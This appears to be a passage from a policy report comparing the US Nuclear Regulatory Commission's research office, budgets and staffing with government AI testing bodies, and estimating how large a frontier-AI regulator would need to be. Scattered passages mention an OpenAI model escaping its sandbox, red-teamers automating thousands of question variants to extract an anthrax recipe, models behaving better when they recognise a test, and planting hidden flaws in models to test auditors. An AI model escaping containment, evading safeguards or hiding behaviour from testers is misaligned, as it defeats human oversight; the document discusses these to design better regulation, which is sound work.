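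*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a similar proposal, points out that an industry-funded body could recruit staff at market wages and borrow research and safety staff from the companies to help write its audit rules. It responds to the charge of regulatory capture by arguing that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would make some of that influence public. That may be true, but the borrowed employees would be helping to write rules for companies they planned to return to.

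FINRA's own record is a warning about weak enforcement. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted", it applied the label to none. Kahn wrote that SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, had counted at least 13 firms that deserved it. A former FINRA enforcement chief has said the fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules.

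Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads the safety research organization LawZero, accepted that there were practical reasons to start with a voluntary system but wanted a precise plan for making it mandatory. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further and wanted a federal agency that from its first day could block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Hassabis's plan adopts FINRA's funding model but not its constant monitoring. FINRA receives automated reports on every trade in US securities markets and searches them for signs of manipulation, while Hassabis's plan centers on tests in the last 30 days before release. Tests that late would have missed the sandbox escape at OpenAI.

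Nguyen and colleagues proposed changes that would bring the plan closer to supervision. Companies now give outside testers access voluntarily, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Nguyen and colleagues would tie each company's funding to access in a single multi-year agreement that also covers models the company uses only internally. The body would also certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model. They warned that a body with early access to every leading model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, which is another reason to leave the weights where they are. A company could still withdraw when its agreement ended, unless Congress had made access a legal duty by then.

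## The Commission's own research office

An inspector who notices something strange at a nuclear plant often needs a specialist to work out whether it is dangerous. Many of the NRC's specialists are in its Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, which simulates accidents, pays for experiments and checks companies' calculations. Congress created the office in 1974, after a dispute in which regulators could not tell for themselves whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work.

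### The emergency cooling dispute

Nuclear fuel stays hot after a reactor shuts down because the radioactive material in it keeps decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt unless an emergency system quickly pumps in more water. By 1966 experts at the AEC, the NRC's predecessor, had realized that the containment building might not hold in the radioactive material from a melted core. From then on, they relied mainly on emergency cooling to protect the public from the worst accidents.

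Nobody could break a pipe at a full-size reactor to see what would happen, so manufacturers predicted the outcome with computer programs. The AEC had few experiments to check the programs against. It was planning a large one in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), which would drain the cooling water from a small working reactor, but it kept postponing it.

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four tests on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated the core electrically, let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the same break, according to *Containing the Atom*, the NRC's history of the period.

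The model was more likely to fail than a real plant, partly because it had one cooling loop, while commercial plants had two to four, so the emergency water had fewer ways to reach the core. But the researchers had not expected the result, so their methods might also be wrong about a real plant. One of them was fairly sure that emergency water would reach a real core but said they could not "quantify the margin of safety".

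The AEC's regulators had five plants ready for a decision and asked a group led by Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer, to review the prediction methods within a month. The AEC's reactor development division, which controlled the research money, told Hanauer that workers had taken the test model apart to build a better one and that there was no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve researchers on a related project were about to lose their jobs.

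Reactor manufacturers did not want to pay for more research and thought the AEC should pay to answer the questions it raised. In 1969 they had complained that the AEC's research was too slow to help with licensing and concentrated on very unlikely accidents. In *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era*, a critical account, Leyse (2018) wrote that the AEC had paid Westinghouse and General Electric to test their own emergency cooling systems.

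The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results quiet, but the Washington Post reported them in May 1971. In June the agency issued interim rules before Hanauer's group had finished its work. Most of the group thought existing designs were cautious enough, while others considered the computer programs unproven. Budget officials had for years questioned the need for safety research when the AEC was already licensing plants, but critics now objected that it was issuing licenses before the research was finished.

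A public hearing on the emergency cooling rules ran from January 1972 to July 1973. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the four US reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen utilities and an alliance of sixty citizens' groups. The hearing board's members were AEC employees. In September 1973 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards listed an "independent capability to analyze" emergency cooling among the safety matters that needed attention.

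### What Congress gave the new regulator

The Nixon administration's bill to split up the AEC would have let the new regulator use only outside contractors or the staff of the agency that developed reactors for its research. In a June 1974 report, the Senate Committee on Government Operations insisted that the regulator have its own research staff, independent of the programs that promoted nuclear power.

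The committee proposed giving the new regulator full access to the AEC's laboratories, but not laboratories of its own. The AEC office that handled reactor safety research had 54 staff, all of whom managed research that contractors carried out, mostly in AEC laboratories. The committee expected most of these managers to move to the regulator. It put the net cost of creating both new agencies at about $4 million a year, most of it to strengthen the regulator's research.

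The NRC could therefore choose what to study, pay for the work and judge the results, while scientists elsewhere ran the experiments. This was much cheaper than building a second set of laboratories. However, the laboratories came under the control of the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power and is a much bigger customer of theirs than the NRC.

The events of 1971 suggest this conflict of interest is manageable. Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had found the problems with emergency cooling, and AEC managers had tried to keep the findings quiet. A regulator that pays for a study can at least publish the results and fund further work if the first answer is unwelcome.

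### How a test overturned the manufacturers' limit

The dispute also led to one of the clearest cases of government research changing a safety requirement. The case concerned cladding, the thin zirconium alloy tubes that hold a reactor's fuel. Very hot cladding reacts with steam and becomes brittle. If it then shatters, the core can collapse, and emergency water may not be able to flow through it.

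Manufacturers claimed that the cladding would hold as long as the core stayed below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee tested this and found that time mattered as well as temperature. Cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, and after 35 minutes at only 1,950. They also found that the cladding might swell by more than 100 percent, enough to obstruct the water, while industry tests had put the maximum at 60 percent.

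In June 1971 the AEC set the limit at 2,300 degrees, 400 below the manufacturers' figure. Owners then had to show by calculation that their reactors would stay under it in an accident. Running a reactor at lower power makes this easier because the fuel starts cooler and gives off less heat after shutdown. The AEC expected two reactors in Florida to cut power by 7 or 8 percent, and reactors in New York and South Carolina to cut it by about 2 percent.

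The Oak Ridge researchers worried that even 2,300 degrees was too high in some conditions. A rough interpolation between their two results suggests that cladding would become brittle after five or six minutes at 2,300 degrees. In December 1973 the AEC lowered the limit to 2,200 degrees.

The regulators also had to check the computer programs that manufacturers would use to show compliance with the new rules, so a company could no longer rely on a calculation that only its own engineers understood. In late 1974 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards concluded that all four manufacturers' models would comply only with further changes that the regulatory staff required.

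### Accident codes and the checks they make possible

The NRC now makes many of its checks with computer programs called codes. An accident code divides a reactor into many small volumes and calculates how water, steam and heat move between them over a series of short steps. For the water in one volume, each step looks roughly like this:

New mass = old mass + (flow in − flow out) × length of the step

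The NRC's main computer code for the cooling system is TRACE. It repeats calculations of energy and momentum thousands of times to follow an accident from the first break in a pipe. If the fuel begins to melt, analysts use MELCOR, which Sandia National Laboratories develops for the NRC, to estimate how far the damage spreads and how much radioactive material escapes. Other codes estimate how likely an accident is and how it would affect people's health and the economy.

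Many of the formulas in a code, such as those for how steam and water flow together through a pipe, come from experiments. Researchers validate a code by comparing its predictions with experimental results. According to Idaho National Laboratory, each of its safety tests either confirmed a prediction or helped researchers improve the next one.

LOFT finally ran its first test with a nuclear core in December 1978, and the emergency cooling worked. Time reported that the temperature jumped to 516 degrees Celsius (960 Fahrenheit), far below the cladding's melting point, and soon fell to 149. Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the test meaningless because LOFT had less than 2 percent of a typical plant's output. A LOFT scientist replied that nobody had to crash 747s into buildings to test their safety.

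Kendall was right that a small reactor could not prove a large one safe. But engineers have good reason to trust a computer code for a full-size plant if it correctly predicts tests at several sizes.

When a company applies for approval, the NRC can use its codes to make a confirmatory analysis, its own check of an important safety claim. The work usually goes roughly as follows:

1. Reviewers choose a claim to check, often because the safety margin is small or the company's method is new.
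2. Analysts take the design data from the company and build their own model of the reactor.
3. They simulate the same accident and compare results such as the highest fuel temperature and the lowest water level.
4. They change uncertain inputs, such as the size of the break or the time when a valve opens, to see whether a small change causes a much worse result.
5. If their answer differs from the company's, they look for the reason. The company may have to correct its calculation, accept a tighter operating limit or change the design.

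NRC staff did their own calculations on boron in NuScale's larger reactor and reached the same answer as the company. Agreement is also useful, because reviewers can more confidently approve a design with a small safety margin when two separate calculations support it.

An early NRC research plan distinguished licensing simulation codes, which build in the cautious assumptions that the rules require, from "best estimate" codes, which are meant to predict what would really happen. Comparing their results gives analysts an idea of how much extra margin the rules provide.

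A confirmatory analysis can still miss a mistake that the company and the NRC share. If the company supplies the wrong pipe dimensions, both models will be wrong. Before Davis-Besse, the NRC and the industry both believed that plants would notice a leaking nozzle in time, so a second calculation would have been based on the same belief.

### The office after the 2026 reorganization

The NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2026) describes three divisions within the office. One covers engineering and the risk of accidents, with branches for materials, fire, electrical systems and human error. Another maintains the accident codes and studies fuel, radiation and outside hazards such as earthquakes. The third trains staff across the agency.

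The training division is new to the office. The NRC's *Changes Ahead* (2026) describes moving technical training there from the human resources office. This could help new staff learn from the people who build the codes, but future counts of the office's researchers will have to exclude the trainers. The same reorganization combined licensing and inspection within each main area of work but left research separate, so the analysts do not report to the managers responsible for finishing license reviews on time.

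The office also studies operating experience. For example, it estimates how close serious events at plants came to damaging a reactor core. King used trends of this kind to argue for fewer inspections.

### Fewer people and less money

In the early 1980s, when the NRC was still paying for large experiments, it spent roughly $200 million a year on research, close to half of its budget. In 2026 it budgeted $66.2 million for research, about 7 percent of the total and, after inflation, around a tenth of the earlier amount. Some of the decline was reasonable, since the agency had answered many of the original questions about cooling and the LOFT reactor ran its last test in 1985.

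The NRC's 2027 budget request would continue the decline.

| Research on | 2025, used | 2026 budget | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating reactors | 114 posts, $45.0 million | 99 posts, $42.6 million | 88 posts, $36.0 million |
| New reactors | 49 posts, $20.4 million | 57 posts, $19.1 million | 46 posts, $14.7 million |
| Spent fuel and transport | 2 posts, $2.5 million | 4 posts, $2.8 million | 4 posts, $2.7 million |
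| Other materials and waste | 2 posts, $1.4 million | 3 posts, $1.6 million | 3 posts, $1.4 million |
| Total | 167 posts, $69.3 million | 163 posts, $66.2 million | 141 posts, $54.8 million |

Research funding would fall by 17 percent from 2026 to 2027, about twice as fast as the agency's whole budget. The NRC says it is concentrating on high-priority work for operating reactors and moving resources from preparing for advanced reactors to licensing them. It plans to do less research on several subjects, including computer modeling, fusion, very small reactors and digital controls.

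This shift will help the NRC handle the applications it expects in 2027, including seven for construction permits. But codes built for water-cooled reactors need new formulas and experiments before they can simulate reactors cooled by liquid sodium or molten salt. That work can take years, so cutting it now could leave reviewers relying more on developers' calculations for the designs they know least about.

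National laboratories and other contractors would also get less. The fee rule puts pay and benefits at $154 an hour, or about $228,000 a year for each post. At that rate, the 163 research posts would cost about $37 million, leaving roughly $29 million of the research budget, mostly for contractors. The same calculation for 2027 leaves about $23 million. Through a research contract, the NRC can use a laboratory's furnaces, test loops and experienced staff without having to keep them all year, but the laboratory may let those staff go if the contracts stop.

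### Whether the research duplicates the industry's work

Annual fees pay for most of the research on operating reactors, so the industry funds much of the checking of its own claims. In 2026 that research costs about $449,000 for each of the 95 power reactors, or about 8 percent of a reactor's annual fee. The proposed cut would save roughly $70,000 a reactor. Taxes pay for preparing to regulate advanced reactors, which probably includes some of the research on new designs.

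The argument for spending less is that a company must already prove its reactor is safe. Its engineers run tests, validate their codes and answer the NRC's questions. If NRC analysts repeat a calculation by a method both sides have trusted for decades, they will probably get the same answer and charge the industry for the work. The companies and the NRC can also share the cost of experiments. The research office already works with the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, and with universities and foreign regulators.

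However, two groups can share test results and still interpret them separately. A company chooses which accidents to study and has money at stake in the results. An NRC analyst can study a case the company left out. In the cladding dispute, industry tests had produced more reassuring results than the government's, and reviewers without access to Oak Ridge would have had little reason to reject the industry's results.

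Independent research also keeps reviewers skilled. An engineer who has built a reactor model knows which inputs are easy to get wrong and can ask a company better questions, even when the NRC doesn't run its own calculation. The agency would lose some of this skill if it only read companies' work, or if it paid laboratories for answers that its staff couldn't judge.

The NRC can get these benefits without repeating every calculation. It could spend less on familiar methods with large margins and reserve its own analysis for new designs, small margins and failures that could cause an accident the first time they happened. It should also check a few routine claims at random, because companies and regulators may both have overlooked something in a method that everyone trusts.

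### An AI regulator's own experiments

An AI regulator would need the same ability to test what companies tell it. Suppose a developer says its model cannot help someone break into a power company's network. The regulator could repeat the developer's test, then give the model more time, more attempts or better software tools. A model that fails after ten minutes may succeed given a day, so the developer's test could be accurate but misleading. The Oak Ridge researchers similarly learned more about cladding by changing how long they heated it.

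The regulator should find out whether a test works before relying on it. Its staff could train a small model with a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to add security holes to software under certain conditions. They could then give the model to testers who did not know about the flaw and count how often they found it. If most testers missed it, a clean result on a developer's model would be weak evidence that the model had no such flaw.

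Kendall's objection to LOFT would also apply here, because a small model with a planted flaw may behave differently from a frontier model with an unintended one. Testing the developer's finished model as well would reduce this problem.

#### Computers and staff

The NRC's 2026 budget leaves $29 million for research after salaries. If an advanced AI chip rented for $3 an hour, that would keep about 1,100 chips running all year. This would be enough to run many tests and train small models, but not to train a frontier model, which can cost more than $100 million. The regulator would therefore still need access to the companies' models.

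An AI regulator would probably have to do more of its own research than the NRC does. The NRC can hire laboratories that have decades of experience and don't sell reactors. Government AI institutes and independent testing groups do some of this work for AI, but many of the people with the right skills work for the developers. The regulator could still use contractors for specialized subjects, such as biology, as long as its own staff could design the experiments and recognize a bad result.

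#### Why AI tests wear out sooner

A reactor code can stay useful for decades because the physics of boiling water does not change and most reactors run for a long time. TRACE grew out of codes that researchers began writing in the 1970s, and engineers still compare new codes with old LOFT results. They must update a code for a new fuel or design but can keep much of the earlier work.

A test of an AI model can lose its value within months. New models may answer every question correctly, so testers cannot tell which is more dangerous. The questions may leak into the data that developers use for training. A model may also recognize a test and behave better than usual. The same model may become more capable when someone connects it to new tools.

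The regulator could keep assets such as secure computers, software for running experiments and records of how earlier models behaved for longer than it could keep the tests. Its staff would also get better at noticing when a test had stopped working. But it would need to pay for new tests every year. The NRC cut its research sharply after the 1980s and could still use the codes and experiments it had paid for. An AI regulator that made similar cuts might have mostly outdated tests within a year or two.

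Congress could protect this work by setting a minimum share of the regulator's budget for research. Otherwise managers facing a release deadline would be tempted to move researchers into reviews.

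## Government AI bodies in 2026 and the size of the gap

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that tests or oversees frontier AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a little over 100 technical staff, while the NRC has 2,802 budgeted posts. A fair measure of the gap has to allow for two differences. None of the three AI bodies licenses models, and the NRC regulates 95 power reactors as well as thousands of hospitals, factories and other users of radioactive material.

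The table converts pounds to dollars at the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gave £120 million as $161 million in October 2026. The American staff figure is an estimate, explained below.

| Body | Staff | Yearly money | Who pays | Can it demand information? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | 2,802 posts, 163 of them in research | $971.5 million, including $66.2 million for research | Mostly industry | Yes | Yes |
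| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical, plus policy, operations and strategy teams | £60 million (about $80 million) for research | Taxpayers | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Perhaps 30 | About $10 million | Taxpayers | No | No |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 of all kinds in 2025 | Part of the European Commission's budget | EU budget | Yes | It can restrict or withdraw a model |

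### Britain's institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced what is now the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. By spring 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, according to the annual report of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, puts its total workforce at roughly 100. But AISI lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately from its "100+ technical staff", so the total must be higher.

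AISI's testers look for ways around a model's safeguards. The Star describes a session in which four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of variations of the question until it gave them a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it reports them to the developers so they can be fixed.

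AISI's research budget for 2026–27 is £60 million, £9 million less than the year before, according to DSIT (2026). The cut follows the government's 2025 Spending Review, which gave the institute £240 million in total (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*), enough for four years at £60 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million without saying over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, the new money would raise the yearly budget to about £100 million.

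Even before that increase, Britain's AISI has about a fifth more money for research than the NRC, though computing for AI tests may use up much of the difference.

AISI pays its staff, other than senior leaders, up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), which is almost exactly the top of the US government's main pay scale. Many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. AISI's record shows that a government can recruit at least a hundred good AI engineers at civil service pay. How long they will stay is unclear, and some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave.

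Like the NRC, AISI faces a reorganization it did not ask for. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband DSIT and move its work into a larger business department. Computer Weekly quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, as saying that such a change takes about 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models". He wanted an assurance that AISI would not lose momentum.

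### The American and European bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, will receive about $10 million this year, according to The Star. Anthropic takes in that much roughly every 80 minutes. At the NRC's average of $347,000 a post, $10 million would pay for about 29 people, with nothing left for computing.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has the widest legal powers of the three bodies. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators as well as technologists. Some of them promote European AI research and help companies adopt the technology, so only part of the staff examines frontier models, and the total is a poor measure of the office's capacity to test them.

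### Who can demand information or stop a release

Developers are not required to show AISI anything. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI relies on companies' goodwill and that only new legislation could change this. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Under Hassabis's plan for testing in the last 30 days before release, a 17-day delay would have used up more than half of the testing period.

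British ministers have defended the voluntary arrangement. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a similar answer in April 2026, describing AISI's role as building evidence to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

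The American center also depends on voluntary access, and the White House has had more influence over companies than the center has. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a peer's complaint that President Trump gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make two models, Mythos and Fable, unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. If the peer was right, the US government can restrict a model very quickly. But nobody can review a safety case in 90 minutes, and a company cannot prepare for a decision made without published criteria.

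The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission formal powers over general-purpose AI models, which it has been able to use since August 2026. The Commission can require documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or make the developer withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its 2026 revenue pace.

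Even so, the EU has no equivalent of a reactor license. A developer may release a model without the AI Office's approval, and the office then has to find a reason to act. The NRC's reviewers can wait until a company has convinced them. An office that acts after release needs fewer people because it can choose its cases, but it has to build each case itself.

### Scaling by revenue

The best-known estimate of how many people an AI regulator needs comes from *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024). The paper covers nine systems for auditing risky industries, eight in the United States and one in the EU, to see when governments did the auditing themselves and when they left it to private firms. Governments were more involved where an accident could hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking a company's claims was expensive, or the information was sensitive. They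 also tended to do more when a few companies dominated the market.

Stein and colleagues then counted the staff who worked on each type of audit and scaled seven of the counts to an AI industry with $25 billion in yearly US revenue. The method amounts to one line:

Scaled staff = staff in the other industry × $25 billion ÷ that industry's revenue

The last column of the table applies the same ratios to $68 billion, which is Anthropic's revenue alone at its third-quarter pace. These figures are low for the whole industry because they leave out OpenAI, Google and other companies. They would double if the industry earned twice as much as Anthropic.

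| What the auditors check | Staff counted | Scaled to $25 billion | Scaled to $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 3,400–5,440 |
| Aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 | 1,630–2,450 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 | 680–1,090 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 270–540 |
| Securities | 30 | Under 30 | Under about 80 |
| Telecom devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | Under about 80 |
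| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | Under about 80 |

The paper concludes that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of people to audit AI. It adds that the body would probably need a high share of technical specialists, who make up 70 to 90 percent of staff in the aircraft and medical device rows.

#### The nuclear row

The row that seems most relevant to the NRC is the least reliable, though it produces the largest result in the table. It counts only the 40 people who audit nuclear plants' defenses against hackers and leaves out everyone who inspects pumps, reviews designs or studies accidents.

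An increase from 40 people to between 1,250 and 2,000 would be correct only if the nuclear industry's revenue were $500 million to $800 million a year, about what two large reactors earn. At $40 a megawatt-hour, a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor takes in about $315 million a year, so 95 of them would take in about $30 billion.

The paper probably divided by spending on nuclear cybersecurity instead of the nuclear industry's total revenue. If so, the calculation measures auditors against security spending for nuclear power but against total revenue for AI. To be consistent, it would use what AI companies spend on cybersecurity. The power grid row has the same oddity, since it implies an industry worth at most $3 billion.

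The next table redoes the nuclear row with $30 billion in revenue and adds larger parts of the NRC.

| NRC staff counted | Number | Scaled to $25 billion | Scaled to $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity auditors | 40 | 33 | 91 |
| Oversight of operating reactors | 485 | 404 | 1,099 |
| All work on operating reactors | 1,380 | 1,150 | 3,128 |
| Whole agency | 2,802 | 2,335 | 6,351 |

With the correction, the 40 auditors scale to 33, a tiny fraction of the published range of 1,250 to 2,000. That range is close to what the method gives for all of the NRC's work on operating reactors, so someone who cites the nuclear row as the size of an AI regulator modeled on the NRC would be roughly right, but only by coincidence.

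The paper's conclusion holds without the nuclear row, because three other rows also reach the hundreds. But the remaining rows range from under 30 to 900, and choosing among them is a matter of judgment. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on how critical its audits were. Nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66, aviation 2.43 and company accounts 1.43. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, so it might resemble nearly any industry on the list.

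#### Why revenue is a poor guide

The results at $68 billion show the method's main weakness, which is that the number of inspectors depends on revenue. If Anthropic doubled its prices and kept its customers, the formula would double the number of inspectors even if the company had trained no new models. The formula could also assign too few inspectors, which is more dangerous. If a developer trained a very capable model and used it only internally, as OpenAI was doing with the model that escaped its sandbox, that model would earn nothing and the formula would assign nobody to it.

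Stein and colleagues call their figures a "first, simplistic estimate" and acknowledge that the size of the AI industry need not match the demand for audits. Revenue is still useful for judging what an industry can afford. In nuclear power it also tracks the need for oversight fairly well, because twice the revenue usually means twice as many reactors.

### Scaling by company

Scaling by the number of companies avoids the problem of fast-growing revenue. The NRC oversees power reactors at about 54 sites, so dividing its posts by 54 gives its staff per site. The table applies those ratios to three and to six frontier developers, counting each developer as one site.

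| NRC posts counted | Posts per site | Three developers | Six developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of operating reactors (485) | 9 | 27 | 54 |
| All work on operating reactors (1,380) | 26 | 77 | 153 |
| Whole agency (2,802) | 52 | 156 | 311 |

The top row is the closest match for permanent supervisors in AI companies. Its nine posts cover the two resident inspectors, the regional specialists who visit, and the people who manage the inspection program. The middle row adds licensing, research, rule writing and other work that an AI regulator would also need. The bottom row is too high as a ratio because it includes people who regulate hospitals, fuel factories and old uranium mills. But its posts for new reactors would have an equivalent at an AI regulator.

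By this measure, AISI already looks like a full-sized regulator. Its technical staff of just over 100 is within the range for all operating-reactor work and about twice the number needed to oversee six developers. The American center could oversee three developers at the NRC's ratio, but would have no one left to write rules or do research.

But a nuclear site and an AI developer are different units. One company may own several nuclear sites, and much of what the NRC checks at each is similar. A developer runs many research projects, releases several models a year and serves customers in every industry. It might need as many supervisors as a whole fleet of reactors, or as a large bank. Supervising three to six developers with teams of 15 to 20, the size the Federal Reserve used for its largest banks in 2014, would take 45 to 120 people.

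The NRC's ratios will also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Its 2027 budget request would cut oversight from 9 posts a site to about 8, and the whole agency from 52 posts a site to 48. An AI regulator that covered three developers and was tied to the whole-agency ratio would lose 12 of its 156 posts because nuclear plants had become safer, or because Congress wanted to save money.

### Scaling by task

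The most direct way to estimate the number of reviewers needed is to multiply the number of models a year by the hours each review takes, then divide by the NRC's 1,481 direct hours per person.

Suppose five developers each release three important models a year, for a total of 15 reviews. The table shows how many reviewers a regulator would need in that year, a quieter year and a busier year, for reviews of different lengths.

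| Hours per review | 6 reviews a year | 15 reviews a year | 30 reviews a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 6,000 | 24 | 61 | 122 |
| 45,000 | 182 | 456 | 912 |
| 179,395 | 727 | 1,817 | 3,634 |

A 1,000-hour review would take about six people a month. They could run existing tests and try to break the model's safeguards, but would have little time to investigate anything surprising. The 6,000-hour review assumes separate teams for three dangers: hacking, biological weapons and deception. Stein and colleagues think some audits could need up to a dozen people for a single threat. Three teams of that size would have 36 people, who would work about 6,000 hours in a month.

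The last two rows use hours from nuclear reviews. The NRC's new fee cap for a construction permit implies about 45,000 hours, and the average for a reactor design certification is 179,395. A regulator would need a huge staff to spend that many hours on an AI model in 30 days. These rows would be relevant only if the law let a regulator hold a model until the review was done, or if much of the review took place while the company was still training it.

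AISI's record gives a rough idea of how much staff time a model review takes now. It tested more than 30 models in about 29 months, or a little over 12 a year. If 100 technical staff had done nothing else for the whole period, each model would have taken about 12,000 staff hours. The real number must be far lower, and may well be below 6,000, because AISI was smaller in its early days and its staff also do research.

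These figures count only reviewers. About 56 percent of the NRC's posts are for direct work. At that ratio, an agency with 61 reviewers would need about 108 posts in total.

Deadlines would further raise the number of reviewers needed. Reactor applications take years, so the NRC can move people between them. If three developers released models in the same month, an AI regulator would need 108 reviewers at once for three teams of 36, though the yearly average would be 61. It could keep extra staff, hire outside experts for busy periods or ask developers to space out their releases, which developers racing each other would dislike most.

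### Why the answers differ

The estimates range from 4 people to more than 6,000. Those based on revenue are the highest because AI companies now earn a lot from very few models. Those based on the number of companies are the lowest for a full agency because there are so few companies. Estimates based on tasks depend almost entirely on how thorough each review is.

None of these methods properly accounts for fixed work. A regulator has to write rules, build tests, secure its computers and run a personnel office whether it oversees three companies or six. One good test for hacking ability can serve every developer. The NRC's average per site spreads such work over 54 sites, so multiplying it by three gives an AI regulator a research office only one-eighteenth the size of the NRC's.

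Separating the fixed work from the rest gives a more sensible formula:

Technical staff = fixed core + (supervisors per developer × developers) + (hours per review × reviews ÷ 1,481)

A fixed core of 100 people, about the size of AISI's technical staff, could develop tests, do research and write technical rules. Fifteen supervisors for each of five developers would add 75 people, and fifteen reviews of 6,000 hours each would add 61. If one in five posts were in corporate support, as at the NRC, the total would rise from 236 to about 300.

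The same assumptions give about 230 posts for three developers and nine reviews a year, and about 330 for six developers and 18 reviews. Doubling the number of developers increases the staff by less than half because the fixed core stays the same.

Deeper reviews would have a much larger effect on staffing. If each review took 45,000 hours instead of 6,000, the five-developer regulator would need almost 800 posts. Congress could therefore learn more about the right size by paying for a few trial reviews than by predicting how many frontier developers there will be.

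At the NRC's average cost per post, 300 posts would cost about $104 million a year. AI staff and computing may cost more. AISI's research budget is up to $800,000 for each member of its technical staff, and at that rate the 236 technical staff alone would cost about $190 million. Either figure is at least ten times the American center's current budget, but much less than the NRC's.

The figure of 300 people is illustrative, and the assumed fixed core of 100 is especially uncertain. The figure is still more useful than the NRC's total. It suggests that if the law requires regular supervision and a month-long review of each important model, the United States needs a regulator about ten times as large as its present center, rather than a hundred times.

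### What a head count leaves out

AISI's researchers do not receive information about how developers train their top models, according to The Star, and staff numbers don't reflect this limit. A developer might train a model in a way that teaches it to hide bad behavior, and a tester who saw only the finished model could miss that behavior. Ten people with a right to see the training records might learn more than fifty people without that right.

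Outside help can also make a small body more capable. AISI works with British intelligence agencies, which have their own specialists in hacking and weapons. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. If they divided the work of building tests, each would need a smaller fixed core of staff, although governments will probably keep the most sensitive tests to themselves.

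Stein and colleagues would have private auditors, under public supervision, do routine reviews of a company's management and most of its security. Public staff would test for the most dangerous abilities, which requires deep access to the model and produces sensitive results. This division would reduce the number of government supervisors, but the regulator would still need some people to check the auditors.

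Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The credits will let scientists do work they could not otherwise afford. But a regulator funded this way would depend for up to two-thirds of its resources on two companies it was supposed to judge, and no law would require them to keep contributing.

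There is also little evidence about how well a staff of any size would do the job. Nguyen and colleagues write that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. The NRC's hours come from completed reviews, while all estimates for AI, including the 6,000 hours used here, come from assumptions or much smaller exercises.

### Whether the existing bodies are enough

Britain's AISI may already be large enough for advisory testing. Its staff have found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and developers have fixed some of them. If each test took 6,000 hours, testing 15 models a year would take about three-fifths of the time of 100 technical staff, leaving the rest for research. AISI can also choose which models to test and what to focus on, so it can avoid a backlog.

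Supporters of this approach would rather protect such a team than turn it into a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They want AISI to help build a private testing industry and research problems such as tracing the actions of AI agents. Ministers add that existing regulators already cover most uses of AI. A technical team that companies trust may also learn things the companies would hide from an agency that could punish them.

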